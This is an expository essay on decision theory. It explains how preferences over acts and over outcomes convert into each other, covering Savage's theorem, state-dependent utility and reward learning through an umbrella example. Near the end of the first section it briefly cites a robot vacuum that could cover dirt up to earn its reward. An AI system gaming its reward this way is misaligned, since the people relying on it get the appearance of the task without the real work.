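# Can preferences over actions and preferences over outcomes be converted into each other?

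## Acts, outcomes and what a conversion must preserve

Decision theory studies how the choices of a person, an animal or a machine fit with its beliefs and values. It describes a chooser by ranking or scoring either the things the chooser might do, such as taking the train rather than driving, or the things that might result, such as arriving on time. The first is an act-level description and the second an outcome-level description. People routinely infer one from the other. A commuter who wants to be punctual concludes that the train is better, and a neighbour who sees the commuter on the platform each morning guesses that the commuter values punctuality.

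Several fields have tried to make these inferences exact. Economists and statisticians ask what a ranking of acts reveals about a person's values. Moral philosophers ask whether a rule of conduct, such as a ban on lying, is a view about which outcomes are best. Engineers who train a machine must decide whether to teach it preferences over acts or over outcomes. In each case the answer depends on what the conversion must preserve, and converting even a very small decision can lose more than one might expect.

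### The umbrella

A walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses this example to distinguish acts, states and outcomes. The acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. The states are rain and no rain, which affect the result but are outside the walker's control. The outcomes are what the walker ends up with and cares about for its own sake. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.3, and the walker's utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) run from 0 for getting wet to 1 for staying dry with nothing to carry.

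| Act | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, carrying it: 0.8 | dry, carrying it: 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, no umbrella: 1 | 0.7 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. Taking the umbrella gives 0.8 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the walker should take the umbrella.

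If the value of being dry with an umbrella in hand drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the order of the outcomes stays the same: dry and unencumbered is still best and wet is still worst. But taking the umbrella now scores 0.6 and leaving it still scores 0.7, so the walker should leave it. The ranking alone cannot settle the choice, because it allows any middle value between 0 and 1, and taking the umbrella is better only when that value is above 0.7. The choice depends just as much on the walker's beliefs. With the middle value back at 0.8, the umbrella is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 0.2. In general, the walker should take it when the value of being dry and encumbered exceeds one minus the probability of rain. A ranking of outcomes is enough in easy cases, for instance if the umbrella weighed nothing and taking it could never turn out worse. Otherwise, getting from preferences over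 outcomes to preferences over acts requires both strengths of preference and beliefs.

If utilities recorded only the order of preferences, the figure 0.8 would be arbitrary, and so would any average that included it. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using gambles to measure the strength of preferences, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains with holiday destinations. A utility of 0.8 for a dry walk with the umbrella means that the walker is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of a dry walk without the umbrella and a 0.2 chance of a soaking. The numbers on outcomes therefore get their meaning from comparisons between risky options, which are already very like acts, so acts and outcomes are less separate than they look in the table.

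The gambles do not fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale. If we multiply all the walker's utilities by 10 and add 5, taking the umbrella scores 13 and leaving it scores 12, so taking it still wins. Squaring the utilities keeps the order of the outcomes but turns 0.8 into 0.64, and leaving the umbrella then wins. A conversion that recovers utilities "up to a positive linear transformation" therefore recovers everything that expected utility uses, but one that recovers only their order loses the information needed to choose between the acts.

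Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) derived both the probabilities and the utilities from a ranking of acts. He defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Each row of the umbrella table is therefore an act, and two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one. A consequence can be anything that may happen to the person, and Savage's examples include money, the approval of friends and the will of God. Whoever sets up the problem chooses how finely to describe consequences. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports a common rule that the description of an outcome is incomplete if some further circumstance would change how much the chooser likes that outcome.

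### Choices in sequence

Most decisions are tied to others, and Savage dealt with a series of choices by treating the whole plan as one act. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten, and one of the acts available is "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". He admitted that nobody could follow this method exactly, because comparing every complete plan is beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess.

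Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward, breaks the plan into steps instead. Suppose the walker goes out five days a week and looks at the sky each morning. Half the mornings are cloudy. It rains on 60 per cent of the cloudy days and never on the clear ones, so the overall chance of rain is still 0.3. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given step, here a cloudy or a clear morning. The walker can see this state, unlike Savage's states, which are facts the chooser is unsure of. The *action* is what the agent does at that step. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, possibly with probabilities, and a *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps, here 5.

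A *reward* is a number given for each step. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes the usual approach, in which the rewards in a run add up to a return, and the value of a policy is the expected return from following it. Many versions also give later rewards less weight. If the walker's daily reward is the utility in the table, the average weekly return is 4 for always taking the umbrella, 3.5 for never taking it, and 4.5 for taking it only on cloudy mornings.

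In this setting, a policy corresponds to an act and a trajectory to an outcome. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) derives preferences over policies from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. A policy and an environment together produce a probability distribution over histories, and one policy counts as better than another if its distribution is preferred at every history length from some point onward. The environment limits which histories can occur but is not part of the goal.

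Their histories contain actions, however, and their reward is a function of an observation and an action together. Most of reinforcement learning does the same, which blurs the line between acts and outcomes. In the walker's case, one could write down a reward for each pair of sky and action. On a clear morning, leaving the umbrella earns 1 and taking it earns 0.8. On a cloudy morning, taking it earns 0.8 and leaving it earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. These four rewards lead to the right policy, but no outcome in the table is worth 0.4, because that number is an average of outcome values weighted by the probabilities in the weather forecast.

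The four stored numbers can lead to the wrong choice when the chance of rain changes. Suppose the walker moves to a drier town, where rain follows only 10 per cent of cloudy mornings. Leaving the umbrella at home on a cloudy morning is now worth 0.9, more than the 0.8 for carrying it. A walker who knows the utilities of the three outcomes and learns about the new climate will leave it at home, but a program that has stored only the four numbers will still select carrying it.

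The *advantage* of an action is what the agent can expect after taking it minus what it can expect after taking the best action available in the same state. For the walker, it is zero for the right choice each morning, −0.4 for leaving the umbrella behind under cloud and −0.2 for taking it under a clear sky. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proves that using the advantage as a reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The best action in each state is then the one with the highest reward, so finding it takes no planning, and the reward function is just another way of writing the policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward "entangled" with the environment that produced it. They also prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, a reward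 function must also depend only on the state to give the right policy in every environment. To meet that condition, the walker's state would have to record who is wet and who is carrying an umbrella.

### Existence, uniqueness and the cost of learning

Once beliefs are settled, a ranking of acts can be calculated from utilities, but a ranking of acts can't always be converted back into utilities. Suppose a walker takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.3 and leaves it when the chance is 0.5. Taking it at 0.3 requires a utility above 0.7 for the middle outcome, and leaving it at 0.5 requires one below 0.5. No utilities for these three outcomes, in their usual order, produce both choices, although someone could always reply that the walker cares about something the three outcomes leave out. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask the same question about reward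 functions. They regard reward as a notation. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that it expresses, so one can ask whether the notation can express a given set of preferences.

Whether a conversion exists also depends on how much it has to reproduce. Suppose the walker can also take a raincoat, and ranks it between taking the umbrella and taking neither. Utilities that put the umbrella first and the raincoat last get the choice right but the ranking wrong. If the umbrella is lost, they also get the choice wrong, because they favor taking neither over the raincoat.

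When a conversion exists, it may not be unique. A walker who takes the umbrella shows only that the middle value exceeds one minus the probability of rain. A value of 0.8 with rain at 0.3 fits that choice, and so does a value of 0.6 with rain at 0.5. If both walkers learn that the true chance is 0.3, the one with 0.8 still takes the umbrella and the one with 0.6 leaves it. Theorists say a quantity is *identified* when the data determine it up to a harmless change of scale. A single choice never identifies a utility, and whether a larger set of choices does depends on which choices can be observed.

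Which description is better to learn from examples depends partly on *sample efficiency*, meaning how few examples the learner needs. With the ends of the scale fixed at 0 and 1, the walker's values come down to one unknown number, whereas a policy has to specify an action for every kind of morning. If the walker distinguished a hundred kinds of sky, the learner would have to learn a hundred actions, unless it assumed some pattern linking them. But the single number is useless without the chance of rain under each sky, so learning it is a real saving only if those chances are easy to get from another source.

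The type of example matters too. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) compares what different judgements require of a human expert. To say which of two actions is better in a given state, the expert has to foresee where each will eventually lead, but the algorithm then has little to do beyond picking the preferred action. To say which of two complete trajectories is better, the expert only has to look at what happened, but the algorithm has to work out which steps led to the better result. Much of the difference in effort between the two levels comes from whether the expert or the algorithm has to connect actions with their results.

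The other part is *robustness*, which has two meanings here. The first is whether what was learned still guides choice well after the environment changes, as in the case of the drier town. Psychologists have long used a similar test on animals. As Abel and Ho recount, an experimenter trains a rat to find water in a maze and then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, researchers take that as evidence of a goal, and if it keeps running there, of a habit. Act-level descriptions show the same weakness when tasks are combined. In another of Abel and Ho's examples, a rat has learned one good route to a large piece of cheese that passes a small blue piece, and another that passes a small pink piece. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the large piece, so it misses both small ones. Combining the goals first and then planning yields a route that collects all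 three.

Robustness can also mean tolerance of errors in what is learned, and by that measure the outcome level looks less safe. Suppose a learner puts the walker's utility for getting wet at 0.4 when it is really 0. Leaving the umbrella then seems to be worth 0.82, so the learner recommends it, and the walker loses 0.1 on an average walk. An error of 0.3 would have done no harm. Wirth and colleagues note that a reward function defines a task compactly and carries over to new settings, but that small changes in it can produce very different behaviour. A wrong entry in a policy does damage in one state, whereas a wrong utility enters the calculation wherever that outcome is possible, and a capable optimiser may choose the very plans whose value the error overstates. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, and that may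 therefore cover the dirt up.

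## How Savage derives utilities of outcomes from a ranking of acts

We can't tell from a single choice how much the walker values being dry but encumbered, or how likely the walker thinks rain is. Savage proved in 1954 that if a person ranks enough acts, and the ranking obeys certain axioms, then only one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities fit it, apart from the choice of the scale's zero and unit. Earlier methods had to start with one of the two quantities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with the probabilities. Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain in *On rereading Savage* that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities from bets by assuming that money measures value. Ramsey had sketched a way to derive both, but hardly anyone knew of it before Savage's book.

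The weather alone gives too few states for Savage's method, so suppose the walker also spins a pointer on a dial before going out. Each state now specifies both the weather and where the pointer stops. An *event* is any set of states, such as all those with rain, or all those in which the pointer stops in the top half of the dial.

### What the axioms require

Savage numbered his axioms P1 to P7. P1 requires that the walker can compare any two acts and that these comparisons are transitive. If the walker prefers the umbrella to the raincoat and the raincoat to going without, they must prefer the umbrella to going without. No numerical score could match a ranking that broke either requirement, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive.

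P2, the sure-thing principle, applies to two acts that have the same outcome whenever a certain event does not happen. Replacing that shared outcome with another shared outcome must not change which act is better. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys it. Pawitan and Lee object that the businessman compares only two acts, whereas P2 links the rankings of four. A lottery devised by the French economist Maurice Allais shows the difference. One of a hundred tickets wins, and the four bets pay as follows.

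| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| IV | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Most people prefer I to II, because I is certain, but prefer IV to III. These choices violate P2. I and II differ only on tickets 1 to 11, as do III and IV, and on those tickets I pays the same as III, and II the same as IV. Anyone who prefers I to II must therefore prefer III to IV. Savage first made the common choices, then switched to III, writing that he had "corrected an error". Keeping IV and switching to II would also have satisfied P2. In the proof, P2 is used to count the outcome in each event separately from the outcomes in all the others, which is why the final formula is a sum.

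P3 and P4 separate values from beliefs. Under P3, if a walker prefers being dry to being wet, then changing an act's outcome from wet to dry in any event the walker does not treat as *null* must give an act the walker prefers to the original. An event is null if, given that event, the walker is indifferent between all acts. Such events end up with probability zero. P3 lets us speak of an outcome's value without saying where or when it occurs. This is a substantial assumption, since a sick person and a healthy one may value the same money differently.

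P4 requires that if the walker would rather win £20 on rain than £20 on the pointer stopping in the top half, the walker must make the same choice when the prize is £50 or a cake. The preference can then only reflect which event the walker thinks more likely, so Savage can use preferences between such bets to define "more likely". P5 requires the walker to prefer at least one outcome to another, as otherwise the walker's choices between bets would reveal nothing.

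P6 is a continuity condition that applies whenever one act is better than another. For any outcome, however bad, it must be possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act to give that outcome on any one of them leaves the order of the two acts unchanged. This rules out infinitely bad outcomes. It also ensures that some events are unlikely enough to serve as units of measurement, which is why two states, rain and no rain, are not enough. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

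### The theorem

Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, state the result for acts with finitely many outcomes. Suppose an act yields outcome x₁ in event E₁, x₂ in event E₂, and so on. If the ranking satisfies P1 to P6, there are a probability P for every event and a utility U for every outcome such that one act ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility

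P(E₁)U(x₁) + P(E₂)U(x₂) + … + P(Eₙ)U(xₙ)

is at least as great. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to a positive linear transformation. That uniqueness is relative to the form of the representation. As Elliott (2017) stresses in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, it holds only once we have decided to combine probabilities and utilities by this formula, and it fails if an outcome's utility may vary with the state.

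Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes satisfies P1 to P5. They may not satisfy P6, which requires a rich supply of events that a perfectly consistent person facing only two states would lack. Without P6, the other axioms yield only an ordering of events by likelihood and, as *Great Expectations. Part I* notes, no unique expected-utility representation. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out any infinite sequence of separate, equally likely events that all matter to the chooser. The second requires that if improving an act throughout some event would move it from below another act to above it in the ranking, then improving it on some part of that event would make the chooser indifferent between the two. Their version covers some cases with finitely many states, such as a fair die with only two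 prizes.

### Measuring the walker

To find the walker's probability of rain, we offer a prize that is worth the same in any weather, say £20. We divide the dial into ten sectors, adjusting the lines until the walker does not care which sector to bet on. The sectors are then equally likely for this walker, however the pointer works. By P2, the comparison between two bets does not depend on what they have in common, so a bet on any three sectors is as good as a bet on any other three. If the walker is indifferent between winning £20 on rain and winning £20 on three of the ten sectors, the walker's probability of rain is 0.3. If rain is a better bet than three sectors but a worse one than four, we divide the dial more finely.

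Savage's own proof uses divisions into parts that need not be exactly equal in probability, as long as any r + 1 parts together are at least as likely as any r parts. He shows that such divisions exist with as many parts as we like, and the remaining error shrinks as the number of parts grows.

Savage then derives the utilities from the same kind of gamble that von Neumann and Morgenstern used, except that the probabilities now come from the dial. The walker compares the middle outcome, staying dry but carrying the umbrella, with a bet that yields a dry walk without the umbrella in some sectors and a soaking in the rest. The walker is indifferent when there are eight winning sectors, so the middle outcome has a utility of 0.8.

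The original decision is now a comparison of two bets. Leaving the umbrella at home yields the best outcome if it stays dry and the worst if it rains, and dry weather is as likely as the spinner landing on one of seven sectors, so this act is equivalent to a bet on seven sectors. Taking the umbrella is equivalent to a bet on eight. The walker takes the umbrella because a bet on eight sectors has a higher chance of yielding the best outcome.

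Acts with more outcomes reduce to bets in the same way. Suppose a raincoat leaves the walker with damp legs in rain, worth 0.5, and uncomfortably warm in dry weather, worth 0.9. If we replace each outcome with a bet of equal value, the raincoat becomes a bet that wins in half of the rainy cases and nine tenths of the dry ones. Its probability of winning is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, so it ranks between taking the umbrella and taking nothing. P2 lets us make the replacement in the rainy cases without considering the dry ones. P3 and P4 let us apply values measured across all weathers to the rainy cases alone.

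### Acts that nobody could perform

The bet that fixed the value 0.8 pairs some states with outcomes that could not happen in them. If the pointer stops in a winning sector on a rainy day, the walker stays dry in the rain without an umbrella. If it stops in a losing sector on a dry day, the walker gets soaked even though no rain fell. Savage's theorem applies to a ranking of every function from states to outcomes, whether or not anyone could carry it out. With two kinds of weather and three outcomes there are nine such functions, and only two of them are real options for the walker. Adding a dial with ten sectors raises the number of functions to about 3.5 billion.

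The ranking includes *constant acts*, which yield the same outcome in every state. Savage orders outcomes by the order of these acts, so he needs a constant act for each outcome, although he never lists this as an axiom. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, call this the constant act assumption and show how odd it is in ordinary cases. If a traveller's flight is cancelled, the outcome "arrived by plane" is impossible, yet the traveller must rank an act that produces it in that state. Savage's cook must rank an act that makes a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. The cook can no doubt imagine this, but must also take it seriously enough to compare it with realistic options. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives another example, in which the agent must rank an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin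 toss.

*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends imaginary acts by arguing that we can add them to a person's ranking without forcing any change in how the person ranks the real ones. That is true, but we need the imaginary comparisons to measure the utilities. The walker's preference between the two real acts shows only that the middle value is above 0.7, and the figure of 0.8 comes entirely from a bet that no one could offer. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) points out that if some of these acts are missing, Savage's method of proof fails and we can't derive utilities directly from constant acts. It therefore takes the utility of outcomes as given, separately from the preferences over acts, and suggests that this suits an employer who judges an agent's choices by their results while the agent chooses by a different standard.

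Another way to avoid impossible acts is to describe the outcomes more coarsely. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) recommends treating having an umbrella as part of the act and getting wet as the payoff. Getting wet on a dry day is unusual but possible, since a garden hose would do it, whereas being soaked by rain on a dry day is impossible. But the coarser description works only if the walker minds being wet and doesn't care how it happened. If the walker finds being hosed humiliating but rain refreshing, the outcomes must distinguish between the two, which reintroduces the impossible acts.

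Gaifman and Liu prove that Savage needed only two constant acts, far fewer than he assumed, provided that the chooser prefers one to the other. Suppose the walker can always stay at home, either with a novel (scored 1) or with the ironing (scored 0). Bets with these two prizes fix the probabilities. To find the value of a soaking, consider the plan "go out without an umbrella if it rains, and otherwise iron". Suppose the walker likes this plan exactly as much as a bet that gives the novel if it both rains and the pointer stops in one of two chosen sectors, and ironing otherwise. If the walker thinks the pointer is independent of the weather, the probability of winning the novel is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Dividing by the 0.3 probability of rain gives a soaking the value 0.2, without the walker having to imagine getting rained on in sunny weather.

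The result covers every outcome that some act could bring about, and every act with finitely many outcomes, which seems enough for practical purposes. It still assumes that the walker can combine any two acts into a third that matches one if a given event occurs and the other if it doesn't. "Take the umbrella if it is going to rain this afternoon, and otherwise leave it" therefore counts as an act, though nobody could follow it without a perfect forecast.

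### Starting from acts that people can describe

A more radical reply, in *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021), drops the assumption that states and outcomes are given in advance. Someone deciding whether to buy shares thinks about the broker's advice and next year's economy, but has no list of all possible states of the world. In this theory, the person ranks short programs. These combine simple actions, such as "buy 100 shares", with tests, such as "the economy will be strong next year", in the form "if the test is true, do this, else do that". One program for the walker is "if the sky is cloudy, take the umbrella, else leave it", and programs can contain further conditions. If the ranking satisfies the axioms, there is a set of states and a set of outcomes such that each program can be read as a function from states to outcomes. There are also probabilities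 and utilities for which ordering the programs by expected utility gives the person's ranking.

The main axiom, cancellation, replaces the sure-thing principle. For example, suppose one list contains "always take the umbrella" and "never take it", and another contains "take it only under cloud" and "take it only under a clear sky". Whatever the sky, each list contains one program that takes the umbrella and one that leaves it, so neither list is better overall. If the walker prefers "only under cloud" to "always", then the walker must like "never" at least as much as "only under a clear sky". The general axiom extends this requirement to lists of any length.

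Working with descriptions also lets the theory represent people whose choices depend on wording. In an experiment that Blume and colleagues discuss, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When they read how many patients survive, 18 per cent preferred radiation, and when they read the same figures as deaths, 44 per cent did. In Savage's framework both wordings describe the same act, so no ranking can distinguish them. In the program framework "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are different tests, and a person may fail to connect them. Someone who recognises that they are equivalent must choose the same way under both.

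*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes the effects of actions in the same language as the tests. A basic action has the form "make it true that…", for example that the minimum wage is $15. This doesn't specify everything that happens, since businesses might close or automate. The paper's theorem therefore uses the person's preferences to construct a rule that picks the situation the person has in mind, interpreted as the closest one in which the description is true. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends this to plans with several steps, such as ringing a doorbell and then ringing again if nobody comes. Here cancellation requires the person to treat logically equivalent descriptions alike, so the person can only fail to connect descriptions whose link depends on outside knowledge.

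These theorems have a more realistic starting point than Savage's but reach a weaker result. Savage's axioms determine one probability for each event and one utility scale for outcomes agreed on in advance. In the program framework, the construction also produces the outcomes, and many sets of states and outcomes may fit the same ranking. Blume and colleagues also allow a person to leave some programs unranked, so the ranking determines even less. They cite a result by the economist Konrad Grabiszewski about finite problems. If a person's ranking is complete, transitive and never favours an act that is worse in every respect, then some redescription of the problem's states and outcomes makes that person an expected-utility maximiser. So the claim that someone maximises expected utility means little until we say what the outcomes are. The starting point is also not fully realistic, because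 some programs are infeasible. For example, nobody can buy shares today on condition that next year's economy will be strong.

### Which comes first

These theorems don't settle whether people have preferences over acts because they value outcomes, or whether talk of values merely summarizes their preferences. Savage explained preferring one act to another as, loosely, being disposed to choose the first if those were the only two options. Elliott counts him, with Ramsey and the philosopher Donald Davidson, among those who explain degrees of belief largely in terms of such preferences. The approach is attractive because choices are easier to observe than beliefs, and because a ranking is simpler than a numerical scale. If the axioms are reasonable demands on a ranking, they also justify using probabilities and utilities.

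Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that if a person's utilities are only a mathematical construction from their preferences, "maximise your expected utility" can't be advice. When someone's choices depart from the calculation, the right conclusion is that the calculation used the wrong numbers. Savage's reaction to the Allais bets fits badly with that view, since he treated his preference as the mistake. People also rarely deliberate by consulting a ranking of acts. Gaifman and Liu observe that the cook forms a preference by thinking about how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much trouble it is to wash a saucer.

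Easwaran takes probabilities and utilities as given and asks which preferences they require. He starts from a very weak principle, that an act is better than any act it dominates, and then adds cases in which a person ought to be indifferent. On the walker's dial, a bet on sectors 4 to 7 is better than a bet on sectors 4 to 6, because it wins whenever the smaller bet wins and sometimes when it doesn't. If all sectors are equally likely, the walker should be indifferent between betting on sectors 4 to 6 and betting on sectors 1 to 3. So the walker should prefer a bet on sectors 4 to 7 to a bet on sectors 1 to 3. Easwaran chains such steps to recover all the preferences that expected utility requires, and some more in cases with infinite values, where Savage's theorem does not apply. The method leaves some acts unranked. An observer also can't use it to find out the walker's utilities, because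 it takes them as given.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against inferring preferences over outcomes from preferences over acts. A theorem like Savage's shows that we can represent a person as maximising expected utility with certain beliefs and values. But we can also represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, so the representation may not describe what the person actually believes and values. In their main example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between acts unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers, and chooses, the act that keeps her safe. The theorem therefore assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow.

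A defender of Savage can reply that this Holmes is impossible, because part of wanting something is being disposed to pursue it. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is a further claim about minds, and that the evidence for it is poor. People who know that cockroaches are harmless leave the room to avoid touching one, and people give in to temptations that they know are bad for them. They think the same gap undermines using such theorems to show that people *ought* to maximise expected utility, since showing how we can represent someone doesn't establish what that person should believe or value. They don't dispute the mathematics. The utilities that Savage's method recovers from Holmes will still predict what he does, but they will mislead anyone who uses them to learn what he hopes for.

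## Why the same choices fit many pairs of beliefs and utilities

In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, Aumann, a game theorist, describes a man whose wife is seriously ill. The economist Jacques Drèze printed their exchange in 1987 as an appendix to one of his essays. Suppose the wife is about to have an operation that the husband thinks is as likely to kill her as to cure her. Someone offers him a choice between $100 if she lives and $100 if a coin lands heads. He chooses the bet on her life because money would mean much less to him without her. An observer who followed Savage's method would conclude that he expects her to live.

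The observer wrongly assumes that $100 is worth the same to the husband whether or not his wife survives. His utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that the value of an outcome varies with the state in which he receives it. Savage's axioms P3 and P4 are meant to separate values from beliefs, so we might expect them to rule out his preferences. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls him Mr Smith, makes him a surgeon whose wife wants his professional opinion, and works out four ways he might react to her death. In all four, x dollars have utility x if she lives.

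A cautious Mr Smith would take fewer risks with money if his wife died, so x dollars would then be worth √x to him instead of x. He thinks her death and survival are equally likely. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on an event with probability 0.1 that can occur only if she lives than on her death (an expected utility of 10 against 5). With $9 at stake, he prefers the bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). This reversal violates P4, so Savage's theorem doesn't apply to him and the observer at least knows that something is wrong. An ascetic Mr Smith would find money a burden after her death, so x dollars would then be worth −x to him. He would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, which violates P3.

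Suppose Mr Smith would be downhearted if his wife died and would enjoy everything half as much, so x dollars would be worth x/2 to him. He satisfies all of Savage's axioms, but a bet on her survival is worth twice as much to him as the same bet on her death. The observer therefore infers that he assigns her survival a probability of 2/3, when he actually assigns it 1/2. The error is worse if her death would devastate him so much that no sum would matter to him. He is then indifferent between all bets that pay only if she dies, so her death is a null event in Savage's sense, and the observer concludes that he is certain she will survive.

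### Savage's answer

Savage replied that the outcomes were badly described. The observer should list "$100 and my wife is alive" and "$100 and my wife is dead" as separate outcomes, each with its own fixed value. This surely captures what the husband cares about, but Savage measures values with constant acts, and one of these would now have to give the husband "$100 and my wife is alive" even if she dies in surgery. Aumann had already made fun of such acts in his letter. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes his example: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." Schipper adds that every constant act has this fault once the states record what each available choice would yield, because in some states no choice yields the outcome in question.

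Baccelli also objects that redescription removes too much. If each outcome can occur in only one state, no behaviour could count as evidence of state-dependent utility, yet insurance economists readily assume that illness changes what money is worth to people. Gaifman and Liu's two constant acts do not help much either, because the observer must still assume that the walker's preference for the novel over the ironing is equally strong on wet and dry afternoons.

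Savage seems to have thought his answer was incomplete. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) quotes him as admitting that "the problem is serious" and that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (1990) gave a version of the example that involves only money. Suppose a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states occurs, and a trader is indifferent between receiving $1 in any one of them. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to the trader in every state, the trader thinks the three states are equally likely. In yen, the trader is indifferent between receiving 100 in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. If we assume instead that a yen is worth the same in every state, and that twice as many yen are worth twice as much, the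 probabilities are about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. The trader's bets satisfy Savage's axioms in both currencies, so we can't determine from them which currency has constant value, and perhaps neither does.

### How to build a rival pair

Anyone can construct such alternatives for any ranking that fits expected utility. Let p(s) be the probability of state s and u(x) the utility of outcome x, so that an act f, which gives outcome f(s) in state s, has the score

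Σ p(s) u(f(s)),

where Σ means that we add over all states. Now pick any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and define a new utility that depends on the state:

v(s, x) = p(s) u(x) / q(s).

In the new score, Σ q(s) v(s, f(s)), each q(s) cancels, leaving p(s) u(f(s)). Every act, including the imaginary ones, therefore has the same score as before.

For the walker, p(rain) is 0.3. If q(rain) is 0.6, the utilities in rain are multiplied by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and those in dry weather by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

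| | Original pair | Rival pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rain, dry under the umbrella | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rain, wet | 0 | 0 |
| No rain, carrying the umbrella | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| No rain, nothing to carry | 1 | 1.75 |
| **Score for taking it** | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.8 |
| **Score for leaving it** | 0.7 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7 |

This doesn't contradict Savage's theorem, whose probabilities are unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. But the axioms don't imply that this is true of the walker's real utilities. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls the assumption a convention, since no pattern of choice among Savage's acts could refute it.

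### When the difference shows

Some theorists have seen no harm in the convention. They argue that if both pairs predict the same choices, we may as well use the simpler one and not worry about which beliefs are real. Tsakas answers that people often want to know someone's beliefs for other purposes. For example, an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to know what the expert thinks prices will do, not whether the expert will buy a house.

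The recovered utilities also matter when we combine them with a new probability. Suppose a reliable forecast puts the walker's chance of rain at 40 per cent. With the original utilities, taking the umbrella scores 0.80 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. With the rival utilities, taking it scores 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1.00 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05. The walker should therefore take the umbrella under the original utilities and leave it under the rival ones, even though the two pairs of beliefs and utilities ranked every act the same way before the forecast.

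The disagreement arises because the forecast *replaces* the walker's belief. If the walker instead updates the belief by Bayes' rule, the two pairs still lead to the same choice. Suppose the walker sees a dark cloud of a kind that is 14/9 times as common before rain as before dry weather. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of rain by 14/9, which raises the original 0.3 to 0.4 and the rival 0.6 to 0.7. The rival pair now gives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.70 for taking the umbrella and 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.525 for leaving it. These are in the same proportion as the original pair's 0.80 and 0.60, so the rival walker takes the umbrella too.

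An observer could therefore watch the walker respond to clouds for years without learning which pair of beliefs and utilities is correct. The mistake of picking the wrong pair appears when someone combines its utilities with probabilities from elsewhere, as an adviser with a better forecast would. A learner who infers an expert's rewards from the expert's behaviour faces a similar ambiguity.

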